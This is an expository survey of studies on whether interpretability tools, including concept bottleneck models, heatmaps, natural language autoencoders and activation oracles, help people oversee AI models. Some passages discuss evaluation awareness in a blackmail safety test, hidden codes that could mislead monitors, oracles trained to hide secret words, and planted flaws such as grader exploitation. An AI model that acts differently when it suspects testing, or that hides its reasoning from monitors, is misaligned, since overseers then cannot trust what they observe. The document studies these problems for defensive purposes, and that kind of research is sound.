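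In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and decided whether each one showed a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is harmless. The model scored 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70 per cent of the photographs correctly. The experts could correct any score with a slider.

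Seven of the twelve experts made corrections, 93 in total, of which only 14 changed the model's answer. The experts who made corrections diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the others 78.0 per cent. No group worked without the model, so we can't tell whether the model helped.

When experts left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model 81.8 per cent of the time, which is more often than the model was right. When they used the sliders to change a concept, they agreed with its original diagnosis only 65.6 per cent of the time. Furby and colleagues think that making corrections helped experts trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. But experts are more likely to change a concept when they already think the diagnosis looks wrong, so their disagreement may have prompted the corrections.

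The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with a model recommending moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Half of the participants used a model that was 98.9 per cent accurate, and half used one that was 81.3 per cent accurate. Within each half, one group saw only the recommended move, one also saw the concepts, and two could also change them. One of these last two groups also saw heatmaps. Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide.

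Seeing the concepts helped a little. With the better model, players made 91.0 per cent of their moves correctly if they saw the concepts and 84.6 per cent if they didn't. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent. Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain, and only 23 of the 52 players who could change them ever did.

When players changed a concept, their rate of agreement with the model rose from 76.7 to 83.3 per cent. Furby and colleagues warn that this could be over-trust, since accuracy didn't clearly improve. Some players may also have changed the concepts until the model recommended the move they already wanted.

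In the dermatology study, the experts' corrections made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly stayed as good as before or got worse. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model was using the concepts differently from the doctors. In both studies f was a small two-layer network, so it had no single weight per concept that a person could read. The doctors knew what each score stood for, but had to move sliders to find out how the model used it.

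### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with the help of a model whose concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people distinguished Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. Each model had six concepts, shown on the screen as boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. Everyone classified ten items, of which the model got eight right, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct.

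| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people who saw the concepts did significantly better than people who worked alone, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. The most encouraging result for an overseer is that people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them correctly classified 68 per cent of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer. The sparrow experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

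People mostly changed the concepts that needed changing. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33 per cent of the incorrect concepts and 5 per cent of the correct ones. The difference was smaller with emails (22 and 9 per cent), probably because it is harder to say whether an email conveys time pressure than whether a bird has a striped chest. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed 90 per cent of the time about the birds but only 74 per cent of the time about the emails. A concept's name is of limited use to an overseer if people disagree about when it applies.

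About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, accuracy in that sparrow group rises to 86 per cent, significantly higher than among people who saw only the answer. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models can beat a model that gives only its answer, provided the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them.

Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result, since people who bother to click on the boxes may also look at the birds more carefully. They doubt that it explains all of it, because leaving out people who didn't check the concepts did not produce a comparable improvement in the email experiment. It did, however, raise the odds of a correct answer there from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people who had no help. The comparison is also uneven, because the less motivated people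 in the answer-only group were not left out. A fair test would require everyone in one randomly chosen group to check the concepts.

### When a score carries more than its name

Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six features were visible, and checked the labels by hand. Bird models usually learn from cruder labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that in the standard collection of bird photographs, every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels. A bird photographed from behind can therefore be labelled as having a striped chest. The stripes aren't visible, but the network can still produce the right score if it identifies the species from something else in the photograph. The score then contains information about the species as well as the stripes. Researchers use the term leakage when a concept's score contains information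 that the concept's name doesn't cover.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list of concepts. During training, any hint of this in the biopsy can become hidden in the score for grade.

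Suppose that g gives high-grade tumours a score of 0.73 if there are signs of spread and 0.55 if there aren't, and that f recommends treating the whole body when the score is above 0.65. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as a correct "yes" for high grade, and the concept looks perfectly accurate. An oncologist who sees 0.73 would take it to mean that the tumour is probably high-grade, but the score also encodes whether there are signs of spread, and f uses that information to choose the treatment.

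Corrections then go wrong. If the oncologist is sure that a tumour with a score of 0.55 is high-grade and changes the score to 1, the model switches to whole-body treatment, even though the oncologist has corrected only the grade.

Parisini and colleagues measure this kind of leakage by comparing how much the score reveals about the right answer with how much the true concept reveals:

leakage = I(ĉ; y) / H(y) − I(c; y) / H(y)

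Here ĉ is the score, c is the true value of the concept, and y is the right answer. I is the information that one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. A negative result counts as zero.

If 100 patients all have high-grade tumours and half of them need whole-body treatment, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which treatment a patient needs. The true concept is "high grade" for everyone, so it gives 0 bits of information about the treatment, but the scores 0.73 and 0.55 separate the two groups completely and give 1 bit. Leakage is therefore 1, the maximum. A similar formula measures how much each score reveals about the other concepts.

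Ordinary accuracy may not reveal leakage at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on simple artificial data, and both predicted about 99 per cent of the concepts and 99 per cent of the answers correctly. When every concept score was replaced with the concept's true value, one model still did as well as a version of f trained on true values. The other did 30 percentage points worse than that version, because its f relied on information that the true values don't contain. In another pair, both models were perfectly accurate on pictures of coloured shapes, but one fell 67 points short in the same test. The only difference was that its training had given a tenth as much weight to predicting the concepts correctly.

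Increasing that weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the training objective, which requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, the part of the network reserved for one concept could encode the whole input.

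Their remedy is a penalty that pulls the network's internal value for a concept towards a fixed target, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All high-grade tumours would then get nearly the same value, whether or not the cancer had spread. They also add random noise during training, which masks small differences. A simpler remedy is to train g and f separately and round every score to yes or no before f uses it, which rules out leakage.

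The experiments with people don't show whether anyone would notice leakage. Bogani and colleagues trained f separately on the true concepts, so it could not learn a hidden code. Their participants also saw only blue and grey boxes, so concept values of 0.55 and 0.73 would have looked the same to them.

### Whether some leakage is harmless

Removing leakage can make a model less accurate if its list of concepts leaves out something important. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that such gaps are normal, because nobody can list and label everything that matters for a realistic task. In one experiment, models identified bird species using only 22 named concepts. A model designed to prevent leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time. Another model, which had 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concept scores, was right 73.3 per cent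 of the time, and the two predicted the named concepts almost equally well.

The second model also responded well to corrections, because training had penalised mistakes the model still made when every named concept was set to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part preserves whatever the named concepts leave out, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part that a correction overwrites. The tumour score fails the second condition, because correcting the grade also overwrites the hint about spread.

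The leaky model also seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way as the leak-free one. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and found that the two models had 4.3 of the five in common on average. Two leak-free models trained from different random starting points had 4.5 in common.

This is a good argument for using the leaky model to identify birds, but a weaker one for approving it. The largest weights belong to named concepts, but 500 small contributions can still add up, and the improvement of 26 percentage points presumably comes from them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. But if f uses only the named concepts, they account for every answer the model gives, including the wrong ones. An overseer can trace those mistakes, whereas approving the leaky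 model would mean approving 500 unnamed numbers.

Espinosa Zarlenga had trained models to do well once every concept was correct, but people rarely correct every concept. In the sparrow experiment they made about one change per photograph. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that a correct change can do any amount of harm, however close a model comes to meeting both conditions for benign leakage. This can happen because f can come to depend on particular combinations of named scores and unnamed numbers, including combinations in which a score is wrong. Correcting only the score then produces a combination that f has not learned to handle.

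They then trained bird models with 50 named concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the training method that Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended, correcting all the concepts reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the error was at some point higher than before the first correction. Adding a penalty for harmful steps reduced that share to 51.4 per cent.

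The increases were small. The average order raised the error by 0.0054 at its worst point. By comparison, the error rose by 0.0198 when Verghese and colleagues corrected all 50 concepts in a model that had neither kind of training. A small average can still include cases where a true correction makes a right answer wrong, and the person making it would have no way of knowing.

### Highlighted regions

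Most networks have no named concepts, so people often rely on explanations added after training. For image networks, the usual explanation is a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict what a classifier will do in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. This tests understanding more directly than the sparrow and email experiments, which measured whether people got the right answer themselves.

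The study had 1,150 participants and three tasks, each with its own classifier. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by looking at the background, much like the snow rule in Barnes's example. The second sorted leaves into categories that are hard for non-experts. The third classified ordinary photographs and got half of them wrong. Participants first studied images with the classifier's answers, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps. A different group tested each of six heatmap methods, and a control group saw maps that highlighted whatever stands out to the eye, regardless of what the classifier used.

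Colin, Fel and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of people who studied the images without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

| Task | Uninformative maps | Least useful method | Most useful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Photographs, half of them misclassified | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Heatmaps helped most with the huskies, where people could see the classifier's flaw as soon as they knew where to look. For the misclassified photographs, no method did better than having no heatmap. Grad-CAM, which worked best on the huskies, did worst on these photographs and scored lower than the uninformative maps.

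People shown uninformative maps did worse than people shown no maps on two of the three tasks. The differences were only 5 or 6 per cent and could be due to chance, since each group had about 30 people, but they fit the idea that a plausible explanation can lead people to learn the wrong rule. The study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters had no control group of this kind.

Standard measures of faithfulness didn't predict which heatmaps would help people. A heatmap can correctly mark the pixels that matter without showing what the network found there. Thomas Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), suggests this as one reason heatmaps were of little use in complicated cases, and turns instead to methods that extract concepts from a trained network. These methods again raise the problem of finding the right name for each concept.

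### Explanations that raise confidence more than accuracy

Explanations in words can also make people surer of an answer without making them better at judging it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

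These participants still relied on the AI too little, given that the experimenters had told them it was right about 76 per cent of the time. Over-reliance appears more clearly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), in which language models wrote explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations made people follow the AI's predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, so accuracy didn't improve. Persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide. The study cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which similarly found that explanations based on features or rules often add no benefit beyond that of seeing the AI's prediction.

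If an explanation leads people to accept more answers but makes them equally likely to accept right and wrong ones, their approval is no better a guide to which answers are right. The people who saw concepts alongside the emails did better, catching more of the model's mistakes. One likely reason is that they could check each concept against the email, whereas a persuasive paragraph may offer nothing to check.

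Seeing mistakes in a model's concepts can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow experiment, Bogani and colleagues looked at photographs that the model had classified correctly. People who could see the concepts but not change them tended to reject the model's answer more often when some of the concepts were wrong. People who could change the concepts didn't show this tendency, perhaps because they could correct a mistake and see that the answer stayed the same.

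## Tests of machine-written descriptions of activations

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method in which a language model receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs of English. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which shows people only the concepts its designers listed in advance, this method needs no list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested it on three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and Anthropic has used it in audits before releasing new models.

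### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study (the target). The verbalizer receives a single activation, inserted into its prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to make this error as small as possible:

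error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the activation and ĥ is the rebuilt version. To get the error, we subtract each number in ĥ from the matching number in h, square the differences and add them up. If an activation had only two numbers, with h = (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ = (0.8, 0.6), the error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

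If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.4 and the reconstructor's average error was 0.08, the fraction would be 0.8. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that ignored the descriptions could score at most 0.

The copies can't do this without preparation, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last word. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each shortened text and listed the four or five things a language model would most need in order to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brought the fraction of variance explained to between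 0.3 and 0.4. Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the texts, so its summaries were guesses about what the target's activations might represent.

The next stage of training used reinforcement learning. The verbalizer wrote descriptions, the reconstructor rebuilt the activations from them, and training made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to a small reconstruction error. The reconstructor also learned from the new descriptions. By the end, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

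This objective does not reward text for being true or readable. Gibberish would score as well as a clear sentence if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from it equally well. Some early runs without the warm start ended in garbled text, even though the fraction of variance explained kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from the verbalizer's earlier style keep the descriptions in English, but they do not make them true.

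### Recovering facts that researchers already know

Researchers can test a description on a case where they know what the activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such tasks, and all three Claude autoencoders improved on them during training. Some of the gains were small. On a classification task, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that a description adds anything to the text.

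Critics suspect that the verbalizer may simply reconstruct the input text and comment on it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that this is possible in principle. They trained a model to rebuild texts from activations, and it did so almost word for word when given the activations for every word. From a single activation, which is all a verbalizer receives, it usually produced a text that was similar in meaning but inexact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some descriptions quote sentences from the input, though most of the content isn't quotation.

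Two experiments make it unlikely that the descriptions only reconstruct the input. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used three versions of the same model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever writing it. The words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The descriptions included a version's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions in the text, but another version's word at 2.8 per cent at most. The input was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations.

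Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave verbalizers activations that no text had produced. For the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen", for example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". Across four models, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the word that completed the analogy, and almost none contained the subtracted word.

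Descriptions can also reveal information that is missing from a model's answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small open model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either the text or the descriptions. An overseer who could give the text to a stronger model would therefore have less use for the descriptions, at least for facts of this kind.

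Most descriptions also don't mention what the overseer is looking for. In three of the four datasets that Torrielli and colleagues studied, between 1.3 and 30 per cent of descriptions concerned the threat, such as a hidden instruction in a document. An overseer who reads a few descriptions and finds nothing alarming has therefore learned very little. Reading all of them is often impractical, since Anthropic's verbalizers write about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation. But on those three datasets, picking 5 per cent of positions by their place in the conversation kept about 96 per cent of the success rate.

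### Whether the words have their ordinary meaning

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "trademark" and "copyright" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstructor would be using the same text as before, so every error would stay the same, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong wherever either word appeared.

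The proof shows what could happen, and experiments can test whether it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the descriptions, shuffle their points or translate them into French, then gave the altered descriptions to the reconstructor. If the information were hidden in the choice or order of words, these changes should have destroyed much of it. The fraction of variance explained fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training.

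Denamganaï tested a reconstructor trained with a different verbalizer, so it could not have learned a code private to the original pair. For the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, this outside reconstructor distinguished true accounts of a conversation from false ones as well as the original reconstructor did. For the Gemma-3-12B autoencoder, the original did better by 12 percentage points, but only when the true account kept its original wording. The Gemma autoencoder may therefore use some private convention, but there is little sign that either autoencoder's descriptions are written entirely in a private code.

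A description in ordinary words can still be false. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) warm-started an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on entirely implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible, yet it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. A judge rated only 7.6 per cent of the standard version's statements as plausible. Training for reconstruction doesn't correct a bad start by itself, so much of what makes a description sensible must come from the summaries used in the warm start.

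### How often the descriptions are false

False statements about the input are easy to find, because anyone can compare a description with the text. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such statements confabulations. The verbalizers produced them at a substantial rate, and that rate stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved.

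Statements about a text's theme were true more often than statements about details such as names or quotations, though even the false details were usually related to the subject. Statements that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and put little weight on any single claim.

The reconstructor helps somewhat to find false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time from a description, removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one did. But removing a false claim related to the text did more harm than removing an unrelated one, and the results varied too much for the method to check individual claims reliably. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered claims instead of deleting them and found that the reconstruction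 can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the text stated that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". A reader of the description would correctly learn that the text concerned somebody's real name, but would get the name wrong. The invented surnames look a little like "Grizzell", which may be why they helped the reconstructor.

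Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's training procedure on three open models. Unlike Anthropic, they found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The difference could be due to the models or to how each team counted. Lek and colleagues counted every claim that the text contradicted or did not support, which could include a correct statement about what the model was planning to write. Even so, the rates are very high:

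| Target model | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Repeat of Anthropic's procedure | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Not released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, is meant to fix a flaw in the training target. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor has to give a single answer. If it guesses "right", the error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, so the average is 2. The average would also be 2 without the description, because "up" and "down" each give an error of 2. The training target therefore doesn't reward this true but incomplete description.

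In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the answer is horizontal is enough to identify it as "right". The verbalizer is therefore rewarded for narrowing the possibilities. Lek and colleagues found that the resulting descriptions were about as useful for answering questions as the usual ones, with fewer unsupported claims and clearer writing. They caution that other differences between the runs may explain some of the improvement. Most of the claims were still unsupported, so the choice of target can be only part of the cause of unsupported claims.

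Bazzani and Mossing took a more direct approach. They added a short final training stage in which a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and this made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which made them less likely to be wrong. The judge could also check only claims that the text confirmed or contradicted, so the reward did not directly encourage truthful claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

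### Telling a true account from a near miss

An overseer can use a description that contains some false claims if the description as a whole helps to decide between possible accounts of what the model has represented. Denamganaï tested this with 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of, for example, what the user was asking for. It then wrote as many as eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. Another language model read the verbalizer's description and picked the account that fitted it best.

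Some true accounts stand out from their altered versions even to a judge who knows nothing about the conversation. Denamganaï therefore also gave the judge a description from the wrong conversation, and measured how much the right one helped:

gain = (score with the right description − score with a wrong one) / (1 − score with a wrong one)

For Qwen, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12 per cent. For Gemma, the gain was about 25 per cent. A judge that read the conversation itself gained between 92 and 100 per cent. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account came from, where judges that used the description or the activation gained between 58 and 74 per cent for Qwen.

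This is a hard test for a single description because the activation came from one position near the end of the conversation and may not have contained the details. A simple classifier that used the activation directly gained only 17 per cent on Qwen's altered accounts. Several descriptions from different positions might do better. Still, the result fits the finding about themes and details. A reader can reasonably infer an activation's subject from its description, especially if neighbouring descriptions agree, but should check the text before relying on the description for a name, a number or who did what to whom.

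### Asking questions about an activation

A verbalizer's description may leave out what the overseer wants to know, because the overseer doesn't choose what it covers. An activation oracle instead answers a specific question, such as whether a text is in English or what hidden instruction a model has received. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer such questions when given activations from another model. They used training questions with known answers, such as whether a statement is true of the text or which words came just before the activation. They then tested the oracles on information that was absent from the input text.

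Oracles are more convenient than verbalizers when the overseer has a clear question. But the question can suggest an answer, and a fluent oracle may give a plausible reply without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request to bypass electronic locks, the oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They think an oracle's made-up answers are harder to spot than a verbalizer's because the oracle builds them around the question. They also note that their training recipe was minimal.

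Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, likewise list vague answers and confabulation as problems. They changed the training data and supplied activations from more layers, which made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. They also point out that it is hard to tell whether an oracle read its answer from the activation or reconstructed the input text and inferred the answer from that.

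In Denamganaï's test, the judge gained 19 per cent on the altered accounts with an oracle for Gemma, a little less than with the verbalizer's description. The test doesn't show which method is better, because Denamganaï gave the oracle only a general instruction to describe the text and used a layer the oracle hadn't been trained on.

An oracle can also fail to report something that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes experiments with models that hide a secret word. An ordinary oracle could recover the word from their activations. After further training on activations from one of these models, the oracle stopped reporting that model's word, although other methods could still find it. An overseer therefore can't treat an oracle's failure to report something as evidence that it is absent unless somebody has tested the oracle on similar cases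 where it is present.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

If a description correctly identifies something the model uses, changing that thing in the activation should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

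The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other. They then added a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's real activation at the end of the line:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖

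The number α sets the strength of the edit. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention them. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the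 researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these activations affect the model's choices but question whether the edits reveal its beliefs. The added difference may work like a new instruction in the prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty, which the model could respond to whatever it had represented before. This seems right, and it applies to the rhyme too. A push towards "mouse" could change the ending even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit". The case for the rabbit plan is stronger because earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 used a different method and found the same plan.

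### Awareness of being tested

Overseers most want to know what a model leaves out of its written answers. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it blackmails the engineer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. But one description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model suspected a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in real use.

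Nobody can observe whether the model had this suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken it and looked for matching changes in the descriptions. They generated descriptions for 50 random positions in each transcript and counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test.

- They compared tests with real use. More than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Among 50 real coding sessions, two counted as aware.
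- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, which they had found by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar one that didn't. In all six sets of tests they tried, awareness rose or fell as expected.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts in 11 sets of tests to make them more realistic. Awareness fell or stayed the same in every set, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

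These checks agree, so the descriptions are unlikely to be random. But the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test, and they depend on how many positions the researchers look at. The measure also missed clear cases in the blackmail test, where the model mentioned its suspicion in writing more often than the descriptions did. Even descriptions of activations at words next to a written mention failed to show the suspicion.

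Šekrst and Geld object that the checks show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. The state could represent artificial wording or the format of an exam and still change in the same way. That explanation fits the rewritten prompts well, but it fits the second check less well, because the direction came from a prompt that explicitly announced a test. The direction might still represent tests as a topic, without any belief that one is happening. The two real coding sessions that counted as aware support this reading, because both were conversations about designing tests. An overseer can conclude from such descriptions that the model has represented something to do with testing, but needs separate evidence to conclude that it believes it is being tested and acts differently as a result.

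### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue more broadly that a description can pick out an activation without explaining what it does. For example, a description might contain the claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change it only if the new words led the reconstructor to a different activation.

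The deletion experiment doesn't settle this, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the input text. Nobody could check claims about the model's own processing in the same way. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the two kinds of claim separately and treating claims about what an activation does as hypotheses until somebody changes the activation and sees the predicted effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already use the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. But Šekrst and Geld point out that independent evidence is scarcest for hidden goals and deception, where overseers most need it.

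Training may even make the descriptions less informative about the model's processing. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B mathematics problems to answer without writing out any steps, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method. The descriptions did so more often early in training than later, although the reconstructions were still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer dropped details that helped less with reconstruction, even if an auditor would have found them useful.

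Denamganaï tested directly whether descriptions reveal why a model gave an answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the model chose the hinted answer only because of the hint, and sometimes it would have chosen that answer anyway. The transcripts look the same in both cases, and only a separate run without the hint shows the difference. A classifier trained to detect this difference could do so from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges that read them gained at most 8 per cent.

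Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found no improvement after the early part of training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's classifier shows that activations can contain at least some of this information even when it is missing from the description, though the two tests used different models and read the activations at different points.

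The problem extends beyond hints. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test from claims that a certain change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function, and the claim was that renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would affect how often it did so. The researchers made each change and measured the result, so they knew which claims were true. Bazzani and Mossing report that descriptions from natural language autoencoders gave no help in judging such claims beyond what the transcript already provided.

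These tests concern how a model uses what it has represented. The rationale is even harder to learn from a description, because it depends on how the representation compares with other ways of doing the same task, and a description covers only one activation. As with the palindrome network, a correct description could fit both a good set of weights and a faulty one. An overseer would have to inspect the weights or test the networks to decide which one to approve.

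## Audits of models with planted flaws and reviews before release

A company deciding whether to release a model can use descriptions that are often wrong, as long as they lead reviewers to real faults that other methods can confirm. Researchers use auditing games to test whether this happens. In these games, auditors look for a flaw that another team has planted in a model.

### A model that exploits its grader

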